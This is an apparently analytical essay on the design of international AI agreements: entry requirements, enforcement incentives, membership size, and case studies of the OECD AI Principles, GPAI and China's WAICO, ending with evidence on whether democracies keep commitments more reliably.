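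These problems are most severe if everyone is certain that AI will bring one state decisive dominance. Patell and Guest doubt that governments will be so certain, and think that without that certainty, several modest measures together may be enough to reassure an adversary. By the same reasoning, a state that is unsure whether cheating would benefit it expects to gain less from joining in bad faith, so a lower entry price may keep it out.

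Inspections can deter exploitative states from joining, because every member bears the burden of the visits but only a state with a secret program risks losing that program. They also make cheating less attractive to states that have already joined. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns devices built into AI hardware to enforce rules on its use, argues that verification would reduce the expected value of defecting by making it harder for a defector to build a large lead.

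### Comparing entry prices for AI

The table compares four possible entry prices for an AI agreement. The ratings are judgments about incentives, since there is no record of exploitative states responding to such conditions in AI.

| Entry price | Cost to any member | Extra cost to an exploitative state | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of data centers | Staff time, exposure of secrets | High | Hidden sites |
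| Chip registration | Record-keeping, some exposure of capacity | High if the register is nearly complete | Unregistered chips |
| Disclosure of training runs | Exposure of methods and plans | Low without independent checks | Leaving out the forbidden run |
| Binding domestic law | Political effort, less freedom to change policy | Low unless courts can restrain the government | Exemptions, weak enforcement or repeal |

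Inspection places the largest extra burden on an exploitative state because it directly threatens the secret program, but only if inspectors can go beyond the sites a government declares. Otherwise, a state could open its known data centers and train the forbidden system elsewhere. Patell and Guest note that ruling out secret data centers might require tracking large amounts of compute throughout a country. Chip registration could provide that tracking. A register alone is little burden to an exploitative state that can keep enough chips off it. Combined with inspection, it would let inspectors compare the chips a country has acquired with the chips they can find.

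Disclosure of training runs is a weaker test because the government decides what to report. A state that trains one system within the limit and another above it can disclose only the first. The extra burden on that state rises only if others can check its reports, for example by comparing them with the computing capacity in its registered data centers.

An AI agreement could require applicants to pass a binding law limiting the systems their companies may train, much as the World Trade Organization requires applicants to bring important economic rules into line with its own. The law would impose a real cost on the companies, but a government that intended to cheat could exempt its military or not enforce the law. How far a law binds the government that passed it depends partly on the country's political system.

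How much a state would lose by meeting the conditions of entry can also depend on its position in the AI race, whatever its intentions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that states' incentives when entering an agreement may depend heavily on the gap in capabilities, and assumes that US models are about seven months ahead of China's. Disclosure would harm the leader more, because a follower could copy its methods. Suppose a cooperative leader would gain 10 from an agreement but lose 12 by revealing how it trains its systems. It would refuse to join, while an exploitative follower with fewer methods worth copying might accept, and the members would misjudge both states' intentions. Requiring states to disclose only how much compute each training run used would protect most of the leader's methods, and an exploitative state would still have to hide any run above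 the limit.

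## Whether excluding states makes an agreement easier to enforce

Even if demanding entry requirements kept every exploitative state out of an AI agreement, the remaining members could still be tempted to free-ride on the others' efforts. M1, which addresses this problem, is the conjecture that states restrict membership when cheating is tempting, because a small group can enforce its rules more easily than a large one.

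### Why large groups may be harder to hold together

Koremenos and colleagues draw on the economist Mancur Olson, who showed that collective action gets harder as a group grows. Suppose a government can pay 10 into a joint AI safety program, and each payment of 10 produces benefits worth 30, which the members share equally. In a group of two, a government gets back 15 from its own payment, so it gains by paying even if the other government does not. In a group of ten, it gets back only 3, so it would rather let the others pay.

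Punishing a violation can also hurt the members that complied. Koremenos and colleagues cite the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke, who considered a treaty among three states, one of which may be unable to comply. Each time that state breaks the treaty, the other two have to stop cooperating with each other to punish it. An AI agreement would have this problem if a member could not control its own companies. Suppose each member has a 95% chance of keeping within a training limit in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of a year without violations would be 86% with three members, but only 36% with twenty.

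These arguments do not apply where states gain nothing by cheating. *The Continent of International Law*, a working paper by Koremenos (2009), summarizes Duncan Snidal's work on how adding states affects cooperation. It tends to make cooperation harder in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but not necessarily in a coordination game, where states mainly want their choices to match. A common format for reporting AI incidents is close to a coordination game, while a limit on training is closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma. M1 therefore gives governments a reason to restrict membership in an agreement on training limits, but not in an agreement on reporting formats.

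### When cheating pays

The lowest discount factor at which cooperation can last depends on three payoffs:

- R, the reward: what a state gains each year while everyone holds back;
- T, the temptation: what it gains in the year it cheats while the others hold back;
- P, the punishment: what it gains each year after cooperation has ended.

If δ is the discount factor, holding back is worthwhile when:

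R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

The left side is the value of holding back forever. The right side is the value of cheating once and then living without cooperation. Rearranging gives the condition:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the earlier training example, T was 5, R was 3 and P was 1, which gives the threshold of 0.5.

The number of members does not appear in this condition. An agreement with more members is harder to enforce only if its size changes the payoffs or makes cheating harder to see, and a larger size can make cheating less attractive. Suppose each state that holds back gives up 4 and provides a benefit of 2 to every member, including itself. In a group of three, R is 2, T is 4 and P is 0, so the threshold is 0.5. In a group of eleven, R is 18 and T is 20, so the threshold falls to 0.1. Cheating brings an extra 2 in either group, but in the larger one the cheater loses the restraint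 of ten other states rather than two.

Robert Pahre had shown that large groups can cooperate under certain conditions, and that restricting membership is then wasteful if the group produces a pure public good. Koremenos and colleagues reply that his result may not hold when information is poor. If each of the eleven members had a 5 percent chance each year of breaking the limit by mistake, at least one would do so in 43 percent of years, and cooperation would soon collapse if every mistake ended it. Monitoring that could distinguish mistakes from cheating would address this problem without excluding any state.

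### Which AI benefits members can withhold

M1 also relies on club goods. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains that members can keep a benefit to themselves if a state can set different policies toward different countries. A state can charge a higher tariff on imports from one country than on imports from another. But it emits a single quantity of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, and that quantity affects members and non-members alike. The table applies this test to AI.

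| Benefit | Can members withhold it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes, through export licenses | The outsider may make or smuggle chips |
| Access to leading models | Yes, by refusing to serve users in a country | The outsider may have its own models or download others |
| Results of shared safety tests | Yes, until they leak | An outsider without them may be more likely to cause an accident |
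| Lower risk of a global accident | No | Outsiders benefit from members' restraint |

Cheating is less attractive when members can withhold a benefit from a state that cheats. Suppose access to chips is worth 1 a year to each member, and a state that cheats keeps its access that year and loses it afterward. T rises from 5 to 6 and R from 3 to 4, while P stays at 1. The threshold falls from 0.5 to (6 − 4)/(6 − 1), or 0.4. For a state that can make equally good chips itself, the threshold stays at 0.5. The leading AI states, whose compliance matters most, are also the most likely to have substitutes.

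Club goods lower the threshold because the group can cut off a member that cheats, which a group of a hundred could do as well as a group of five. They are therefore a reason to make benefits conditional on good behavior, which a group could do while admitting almost any state. They are a reason to keep the group small only when the benefit is scarce, such as when members have too few chips to share.

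A lower risk of a global accident creates the opposite incentive, because a state that stays out benefits from the members' restraint and gives up nothing. It may therefore refuse an invitation. Gilligan notes that this affects how many ratifications a treaty should require before it takes effect. If an AI agreement took effect only after both the United States and China had ratified it, neither could stay out and benefit from the other's restraint.

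### What the case studies found

None of the three case studies that addressed M1 supported it, though two added qualifications. This surprised the rational design project's organizers, Koremenos and colleagues, who had expected states to enforce agreements by excluding those that would not cooperate. They attribute this expectation to the theory of public goods, long prominent in international relations.

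*Situation Structure and Institutional Design* (Mitchell and Keilbach 2001) distinguishes problems in which states harm one another from problems in which the harm runs one way, as along a river. For the one-way case, Koremenos and colleagues imagine German industry dumping chemicals in the Ruhr while the Dutch suffer downstream. An agreement without Germany would be easy to enforce but would bind only states that were not causing the pollution.

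A polluter has little reason to join an agreement that relies on sanctions, since the sanctions would fall on it. Mitchell and Keilbach found that the downstream states can offer to pay it instead. But those states must agree on who pays, and the offer may attract states it wasn't meant for. If a group of governments paid others to limit their AI programs, for example, a state might exaggerate its plans to collect the money.

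An accident in either of the two leading AI states could hurt the other, and each could respond to cheating by resuming its own training. Most other countries are exposed to accidents in both states but pose little such risk to them, so an agreement among those countries alone would leave out the main sources of the risk.

Koremenos and colleagues also observe that states are rarely expelled from international institutions, and conclude that membership is largely irrelevant to enforcement. This does not follow, because members seldom have to expel a state if the threat of expulsion works. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's 2016 book on treaty design, notes that some provisions are useful even if states rarely or never use them.

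International organizations do sometimes expel members. Their responses to Russia's aggression against Ukraine, which Burmester and von Borzyskowski study in *Explaining Variation in the Exclusion of Russia from International Organizations*, included expulsions and suspensions. But those measures punished a war, and an AI group would have to decide whether to expel a member for breaking its technical rules. Expelling a leading AI state from an agreement that limited training would also release it from the limit. The threat would deter that state only if it would lose something else it wanted.

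### Evidence from larger samples

Three case studies cannot settle whether M1 is right, and most later research with larger samples tested something else. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) refined many of the original conjectures and tested them on 234 randomly chosen agreements about economics, the environment, human rights and security. The book has chapters on punishment, monitoring, dispute resolution and voting, but none on membership.

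States also use punishment provisions and monitoring to address the temptation to cheat. According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, when an agreement needs a punishment provision to keep cooperation stable, it usually contains one. Intergovernmental organizations have a formal role in monitoring 63 percent of disarmament agreements, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. States may restrict membership as well, so this does not refute M1. The paper's sample also includes only agreements that entered into force, which leaves out any that states abandoned because they saw no way to enforce them.

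Strict enforcement does not appear to keep the membership of environmental treaties small by driving states away. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) studied more than 200 global environmental treaties and found that monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect on how many countries ratified. Specific obligations reduced the number, while financial or technical assistance and procedures for settling disputes increased it. These treaties were open to all countries, so the results don't show whom members would choose to admit. Bernauer and colleagues also acknowledge that the hardest problems may never produce a treaty, and so would be missing from the data. Inspecting a data center could expose military secrets, so governments may object to it more than to most environmental monitoring.

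Another argument for a small group is that a large one has to settle for weaker rules. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom modeled states that vote on a single policy for the whole group. In Gilligan's simplified version, eleven states are ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution, and the group adopts the median member's preferred rule. If all eleven join, that is the sixth state's preference. If only the five most willing join, it is the third state's, which is stricter.

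Gilligan shows that this trade-off arises from the assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. If a treaty can set a different level for each member, admitting a reluctant state does not loosen the others' obligations. The Montreal Protocol on CFCs, for example, did not require its members to emit the same amount. When it took effect in 1989, its 29 member states and the European Community accounted for 82 percent of world CFC consumption. This view also has some support in a wider set of agreements. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* cites a 2015 study by Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, who used an earlier sample of Koremenos's and found that agreements that demanded more on paper tended to have more founding members.

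An AI agreement could vary some obligations in the same way. A leading AI state might accept inspections and a cap on its total training compute, while a country with a few data centers only had to register its chips. But if any system above a certain capability level would be dangerous wherever it was built, the limit on capability would have to be the same for everyone. A reluctant member could then insist on a higher limit, and the trade-off would return.

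*Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) comes closer to a test of membership. It examines when up to 157 countries ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most members renounce nuclear weapons. Countries in an enduring rivalry with a neighbor ratified at a rate 41 percent lower than similar countries without one. A defense guarantee from a superpower raised the rate by 71 percent, except under the Rio Pact, which links the United States with Latin American countries. Verdier concludes that states stayed out mainly because they had too much to lose by giving up the weapons. On this account, a severe distribution problem narrows membership, contrary to M3.

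Verdier's model, however, gives M1 some support. When cheating is harder to detect, the founders have to offer each state more to make compliance worthwhile, so they leave more states out. On average, fewer countries joined between 1977 and 1991, when inspections were weak, than in other periods. But the founders were also less able to punish outsiders in those years, and the Cold War ended just as inspections and punishment improved, so the timing does not isolate the effect of monitoring. The study also counts states as excluded if they had not ratified, although many had been free to join.

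The same treaty shows that a wide agreement can include states determined to cheat. Iraq was a member, yet after 1981 it set up a secret weapons program that employed 7,000 people and stayed hidden from inspectors for nearly a decade. It was an exception to the pattern Koremenos and colleagues had noted, that states unwilling to commit to the treaty generally refuse to sign it.

### Coverage against compliance

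A group that excludes a rival may follow its own rules better, but it covers less of the world's AI development. Suppose, for illustration, that an allied club covers 75 percent of frontier development and 90 percent of that complies, while a wide agreement that includes the rival covers 95 percent and 70 percent of that complies. Compliant development is then 67.5 percent of the total under the club and 66.5 percent under the wide agreement. If risk falls in proportion to that share, the two reduce risk by almost the same amount, and the wide agreement would reduce it more if its compliance rose to 72 percent.

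The risk may not fall in proportion. If a system that escaped its developers' control in one country could harm every country, safety would depend on the least careful developer. The figures 0.9 and 0.7 would then have to be the probabilities that every member complies, and outsiders would also have to avoid a disaster. Suppose the probability that outsiders avoid one is 0.3 when the rival is outside and 0.7 when only 5 percent of development is outside. The probability that both conditions hold is then 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for the club and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for the wide agreement.

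The table starts from this second case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption when one unsafe developer endangers all | Allied club | Wide agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |
| Developers outside the club are safe with probability 0.6 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |
| All members of the wide agreement comply with probability 0.35 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.25 |
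| Developers outside the wide agreement are safe with probability 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |

The club does better if the developers it excludes are safe with a probability above about 0.54. They might be that safe if the rival government feared an accident as much as the members did and regulated its own companies. A government that considers its rival reckless should therefore be more reluctant to exclude it, if membership would restrain the rival at all.

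The wide agreement loses its advantage if the probability that all its members comply falls below about 0.39. This could happen if the rival's presence led other members to expect cheating and cheat first. Admitting many smaller countries would lower this probability less, since a state with no frontier developers can hardly break a limit on frontier training. Such a state could still host another state's hidden data center, which is a reason to include it.

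Coverage can also change after the agreement takes effect. If the club's members slowed down while outsiders did not, the share of development it covered might fall from 75 to 60 percent. In the proportional case, its score would drop to 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, well below the wide agreement's 0.665. If the members could slow the outsiders, for instance by denying them chips, and raise the club's coverage to 85 percent, its score would be about 0.77.

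These scores measure only safety, not governments' fear of falling behind. A government may prefer the club because a rival inside the agreement could cheat in secret while everyone else held back. But if the club limits its own members' training, an excluded rival can overtake them openly. A club is therefore better suited to sharing chips, models and test results than to limiting the most powerful systems.

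## Shared values as the entry test: the OECD AI Principles and the Global Partnership on AI

Governments can also choose partners by their stated values instead of making entry burdensome. Two early AI arrangements do this. One is the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries. The other is the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a forum where governments and experts work on AI policy and research. China has joined neither, and in July 2026 it founded its own organization, with no values test.

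### Who may join

The OECD's members adopted the AI Principles in May 2019 and revised them in 2024. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for anyone who builds or deploys AI and five policy recommendations for governments. The principles cover inclusive growth, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety, and accountability. Since the 2024 revision, they have also required that people can override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. Governments that adhere make a political but not legally binding commitment to do their best.

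The Recommendation invites countries outside the OECD to adhere to it. At the start 42 countries signed, including six non-members. The signatories included the United States but not China, according to Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019). By December 2023 the non-member adherents were Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine, according to the OECD (2024). Saudi Arabia followed in June 2025, bringing the number to ten by the count in Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025).

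GPAI was harder to enter. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded it in June 2020. Their *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* committed them to AI consistent with human rights and "our shared democratic values". Membership was nominally open to all countries, but according to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), an applicant needed a two-thirds vote of existing members. Members considered the applicant's commitment to the OECD's values, its record of promoting responsible AI grounded in human rights, and the AI expertise in its region.

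Applicants wrote a letter describing, among other things, their laws on digital surveillance, online content and privacy. GPAI's *Membership and Observers* (2021) suggested checking these letters against outside indices, including ratings of freedom or democracy (by Freedom House, V-Dem and the Economist Intelligence Unit) and an index of AI surveillance.

In July 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's own work on AI. All OECD members automatically became members of the new partnership, which added 16 countries to the 28 countries and the EU that Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* lists as earlier members. The table compares the rules before the merger with the new partnership's rules, as set out in GPAI (2024).

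| | Before the merger | Since the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Vote to admit a country | Two-thirds majority | Consensus |
| Commitment to values | Adhere to the OECD text or accept a copy of its principles | Adhere to the OECD text |
| Annual contribution | €54,000 | €20,000 for members that do not fund the OECD's core budget |
| Member countries, besides the EU | 28 | 44 at first, 46 now |

Membership therefore became cheaper, but any one member can now veto an applicant. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists the current members: the EU, all 38 OECD countries, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, when GPAI (2026) called expansion "on the basis of shared values" an important objective.

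### How China endorsed the principles from outside

In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its AI Principles, the leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20) large economies met in Osaka and welcomed G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD text. The G20 includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia as well as the United States.

China had a full say in the group that issued the document it endorsed, and no other government examined China's record first. Adhering to the OECD version would have meant accepting a text that can be revised by the OECD's governing council, where China has no seat. The OECD's periodic reports on how adherents carry out the Principles would also have covered China. These differences may explain why China accepted one version and not the other, though it may simply have been reluctant to join a Western-led arrangement.

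Whatever the reason, governments with very different views on human rights endorsed closely related principles within a few weeks of each other. An endorsement therefore reveals little about a government's values. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, adhered to the OECD principles in 2025. By then, the OECD had expanded the heading of the second principle, originally "Human-centred values and fairness", to name the rule of law, human rights and democratic values.

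### What the values test screens out

To join GPAI today, a country must adhere to the OECD AI Principles, show that it promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, be able to nominate AI experts, and pay €20,000 a year. The fee is trivial for any government that could afford to train a frontier AI system, so paying it is not evidence of that government's intentions.

Membership also does not restrict what a government does with AI. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), members had no legally binding obligations, and the partnership did not work on national defense. A government secretly training a powerful military system would not have had to end that program to join, and it would not have faced GPAI inspections as a member.

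Assessing an applicant's record is a different kind of test, because members judge the applicant by what it has already done. This works only if the record predicts how a government will behave in an AI agreement. Most of GPAI's suggested indices measured how governments treat their own citizens, which is a separate question from whether democracies are more reliable partners.

The test's value also depends on how reliably it excludes exploitative states. Suppose members think an applicant is equally likely to be cooperative or exploitative, and the test admits 95 percent of cooperative applicants and 80 percent of exploitative ones. By Bayes' rule, admission raises the probability that a state is cooperative from 0.5 to only 0.54. If the test admitted 20 percent of exploitative applicants instead, the probability would rise to 0.83.

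GPAI's published rules and membership lists do not show how often it has refused applicants. The 2022 terms allowed unsuccessful applicants to apply again, so its members at least expected some refusals. A country now first expresses interest by email, and the secretariat may then invite it to complete an application, so a country could drop out at that stage without a formal refusal. The admission of Saudi Arabia suggests that a low democracy rating no longer rules a country out, if it ever did, and the conditions the OECD now publishes do not mention the indices.

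GPAI's 2022 terms also allowed a member to be expelled for its conduct after joining. A simple majority of the executive council or steering committee could open a review, and a two-thirds vote of ministers could expel the member. But an expelled state would have lost little more than a seat in discussions and a role in joint projects. Expulsion may also have become harder since then. If it now requires consensus, as other decisions do, a member could block its own removal.

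### Whether adherents behave differently

The OECD reviewed the Principles after five years and concluded that adherents were carrying them out. Showing that adherence made a difference would require comparing adherents with similar countries that had not adhered. One comparison group would be China and the other G20 countries that endorsed the related principles without adhering to the OECD text. But the adherents are on average richer and more democratic, and might have adopted the same policies anyway.

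Shared values have evidently not led the adherents to agree on rules. The European Union has passed a binding AI law, while the US president told his Chinese counterpart in November 2026 that he opposed global regulation. The Principles recommend that governments cooperate on global technical standards. China, which is not an adherent, has publicly asked for more such cooperation than the United States, a founding adherent, although China gives up little by asking.

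Non-membership is just as hard to interpret. China may reject the values, expect a veto from at least one of GPAI's members, or see nothing to gain from joining. Many poorer countries may be outside because they have too few AI experts to nominate, which is not evidence of whether they would keep an agreement. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine had all adhered to the OECD Principles by 2023 but still do not belong to GPAI, so a country can pass a values test without being in the arrangement built on it.

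### The case for a group of the like-minded

A defender of these arrangements could reply that they were never meant to catch cheats. Governments that already agree on the basics can write common standards quickly, and others can adopt them later. The OECD text has had some success of this kind. Besides the G20 principles, the OECD points to its definition of an AI system, which the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations have used in laws or guidance. Despite China's absence, the text influenced documents that China accepted.

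This defense suits the Principles better than it suits GPAI, whose 2022 terms directed it to apply AI principles in practice, not to develop high-level norms or policy. GPAI was not especially effective at this work, and having like-minded members did not prevent ordinary organizational problems. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) found that it had struggled to establish a workable structure, a stable budget and a clear mission, and said the merger was likely to help with all three.

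If the defense is right, these arrangements are also weaker evidence for M2. The founders would have chosen one another because they already knew they agreed, not because an entry test would reveal who could be trusted. They also had little need to exclude anyone to enforce a shared definition of an AI system, since agreeing on a definition is closer to solving a coordination problem than to limiting training.

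### A comparison of fifteen AI arrangements

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared how fifteen international AI instruments and institutions choose members, coding each from public documents. Four of the researchers are at Tsinghua University in Beijing and one is in Rio de Janeiro. They finished their draft in June 2026, a month before WAICO, China's new organization, was established, so they coded it from its proposed design.

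They classified each entry rule and scored the breadth of membership from 0 (a narrow club) to 1 (universal). A formalization score gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. Finally, they scored how strongly each document emphasized certain principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of these scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

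The table gives nine of the fifteen results.

| Arrangement | Entry rule | Breadth | Orientation | Formalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's proposed organization (WAICO) | Open to all | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Open to all | 1.00 | +1.5 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Open to all | 1.00 | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI | Open to all | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
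| Statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies | Club | 0.40 | +2.0 | 1 |
| OECD AI Principles | Capability | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
| GPAI | Values | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Values | 0.40 | −1.5 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | 0.33 | −2.0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that arrangements with a values test tend to emphasize rights and safety, while those open to everyone are more willing to emphasize sovereignty and development. They read only the two Chinese entries as combining universal membership with a strong orientation toward sovereignty and development. The four arrangements with a values test average −1.25 on the index, against about +1.1 for the four open to all. But two of the open arrangements are China's own, and without them the average falls to +0.5. The BRICS statement scores as high as WAICO, although it comes from a club.

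The index is also skewed toward positive scores, because it adds three principles and subtracts two. A document that fully embraced all five would score +1 rather than 0. UNESCO's +1.0 may therefore reflect broad coverage as much as a preference for development over rights. Some classifications are also doubtful. The OECD Principles are classified as "capability-gated", although the Recommendation invites any country to adhere, while GPAI, which requires members to supply experts, is classified as "values-gated".

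Guey and colleagues acknowledge that other readers might score the cases differently and that they have not tested whether separate coders would agree. An earlier inventory found more than a hundred AI governance bodies, so fifteen prominent cases cannot represent the whole field. The cases include laws, declarations and organizations, which do not admit members in the same sense. Most of the researchers work at a Chinese university and were assessing a Chinese government initiative, which is a reason to check their coding, published for that purpose, but not to dismiss it.

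### The founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization

On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founders included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the organization as independent of the UN system. China had proposed it a year earlier, but *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that no country had formally announced it would join until the signing.

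Eight more countries soon signed, among them Iran, Vietnam and Georgia. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. By November the Chinese foreign ministry was counting 38 founding members, and China had ratified the agreement, according to Mchunu's self-published report *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026).

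SESEC's list includes no OECD countries, nor does it include India, Saudi Arabia, Singapore or Argentina, which belong to GPAI but not the OECD. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both GPAI and WAICO. This fits two of the predictions Guey and colleagues made in June, that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries and that few of its members would also be in GPAI.

Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 147 are not in GPAI and 156 are not on SESEC's list for WAICO. Three countries are in both, so 113 are in neither. Neither organization includes both leading AI states, since the United States is only in GPAI and China is only in WAICO.

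### Is WAICO open in practice?

Any state may join WAICO, according to SESEC's summary of the founding agreement, and members need not accept a set of political values. They do commit to the purposes of the UN Charter and to respect for national sovereignty, which few governments would refuse to endorse. This confirms a third prediction by Guey and colleagues, that the agreement would contain no values-based or political condition.

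Open membership does not guarantee equal influence, however. A council of members will make decisions and a secretariat will carry them out, but WAICO had not settled its leadership when SESEC described it. China initiated the organization, hosts it and has far more AI capacity than most of the other members. SESEC notes that the arrangement could lead to real pluralism or to members adopting standards set by China. In the rational design framework's terms, WAICO has inclusive membership, but one state could still hold most of the control.

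Countries that join WAICO may also lose their place in the United States' AI coalition, if the United States carries out the threat in the State Department's draft letter. A government that stays out may therefore be protecting its access to American technology, and one that joins may have had little access to lose, so neither choice shows whether a government would keep to a limit on AI.

China could admit almost any state to WAICO with little risk because the organization does not ask members to limit their AI development. It plans to train people, match countries that need AI technology with suppliers, and support the UN's work on AI. Members would gain little by cheating on any of this, so M1 would not predict restrictive membership. WAICO's stated aim of narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries is closer to the distribution problem behind M3, but many members probably joined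 for access to AI rather than to dilute China's gains.

### Did Western exclusion cause it?

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* treats WAICO as an example of competitive regime creation, in which states dissatisfied with existing institutions build their own. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi described WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. At the same event, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and objected to a handful of countries or companies governing AI.

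Membership patterns fit this explanation. By August 2026, 34 of the 147 UN members outside GPAI (23 percent) had joined WAICO, compared with three of the 46 inside it (about 7 percent). But the countries outside GPAI also tend to be poorer and less closely tied to the United States, and either difference could have led them to join WAICO even if GPAI had never existed.

China's motives for proposing an organization based in Shanghai may have had little to do with GPAI. Guey and colleagues note that earlier research found China had long wanted to write AI rules and not merely follow them, so it might have wanted such an organization even if it had a seat in every Western one. In the five years between GPAI's founding and China's proposal, the United States also restricted China's access to advanced chips, which probably mattered more to Chinese leaders than a seat in a forum with no binding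 rules.

The exclusion argument has the most difficulty explaining Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, which joined WAICO even though they already belonged to GPAI. They must have wanted something that GPAI membership did not provide, possibly help with building AI capacity. Of the fifteen arrangements compared, none of the eight Western and like-minded ones made development its central aim, whereas six of the other seven did. If WAICO's members joined for help with building capacity, admitting more developing countries to GPAI without changing its priorities would probably not have kept them out of WAICO.

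## Whether a state's form of government reveals its AI intentions

An AI group could admit only democracies, on the theory that governments that answer to voters are easier to understand and more likely to keep their promises. The rule would be easy to apply, since several organizations already publish democracy ratings, and GPAI once suggested that its members consult them.

If accepting inspections is a condition of joining an AI agreement, a government's choice to accept or refuse them reveals something about its aims. A democracies-only rule doesn't provide the same evidence, because a government can hardly become a democracy in order to join, and the rule would exclude China whatever China wanted from AI. The rule is therefore useful only if democracies are more reliable than other states and that reliability extends to AI.

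### The case for trusting democracies

Democracies argue about policy largely in public. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and any foreign government could see how little support the ban had. China's leaders publish summaries of some of their meetings but rarely reveal their disagreements. A foreign observer is therefore more likely to see a change coming in US policy than in Chinese policy.

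Democratic leaders may also face worse consequences for breaking a promise, because voters, courts and opposition parties can punish them. With an AI agreement, those consequences would depend on what voters wanted. If voters saw a limit on training as a concession to a rival, a president might gain support by abandoning it.

Another argument is that governments carry their domestic values into foreign policy. A government that accepts legal limits and compromises with its opponents at home may be more willing to do the same abroad.

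Critics reply that elections replace the people who made the promise. According to Rice University's *New Rice book*, Alexis de Tocqueville worried that frequent changes of leader made democracies ill-suited to foreign policy. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026.

Public debate also tends not to cover secret security programs. The US government guarded its atomic bomb project so closely that Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. An AI agreement would have to cover such programs.

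Autocracies can keep agreements that serve their interests. The Soviet Union destroyed its intermediate-range missiles under a 1987 treaty that allowed American inspectors to verify their destruction. In the same decade, it was building a radar that it later admitted violated the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. An observer could not have predicted from its form of government which treaty it would keep.

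### Evidence from military alliances

Much of the statistical evidence concerns military alliances, since a war shows whether a state will do what it promised. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds used data on commitments between 1816 and 1944 and found that states honored them about 75 percent of the time. Nondemocracies and major powers were more likely to violate them, and Leeds argues that both suffer less for breaking their word. The two leading AI states, the United States and China, are both major powers, so the result is a reason for caution about each. Violations were also more likely when a state's power or policymaking process had changed since it signed, and a breakthrough in AI could change a state's power quickly.

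*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel 2009) later tested the worry about elections, using bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001. In nondemocracies, a new leader who drew support from different groups in society than the previous leader was associated with ending an alliance before its scheduled date, but in democracies such a change had no effect.

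*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) extended the comparison to other areas and covered a century of leadership changes. Democracies were also more consistent in their United Nations votes and use of economic sanctions, but on trade, both democracies and non-democracies were more likely to change policy under a leader with new supporters. AI policy may resemble trade more than alliances, since it benefits some domestic companies and workers and harms others.

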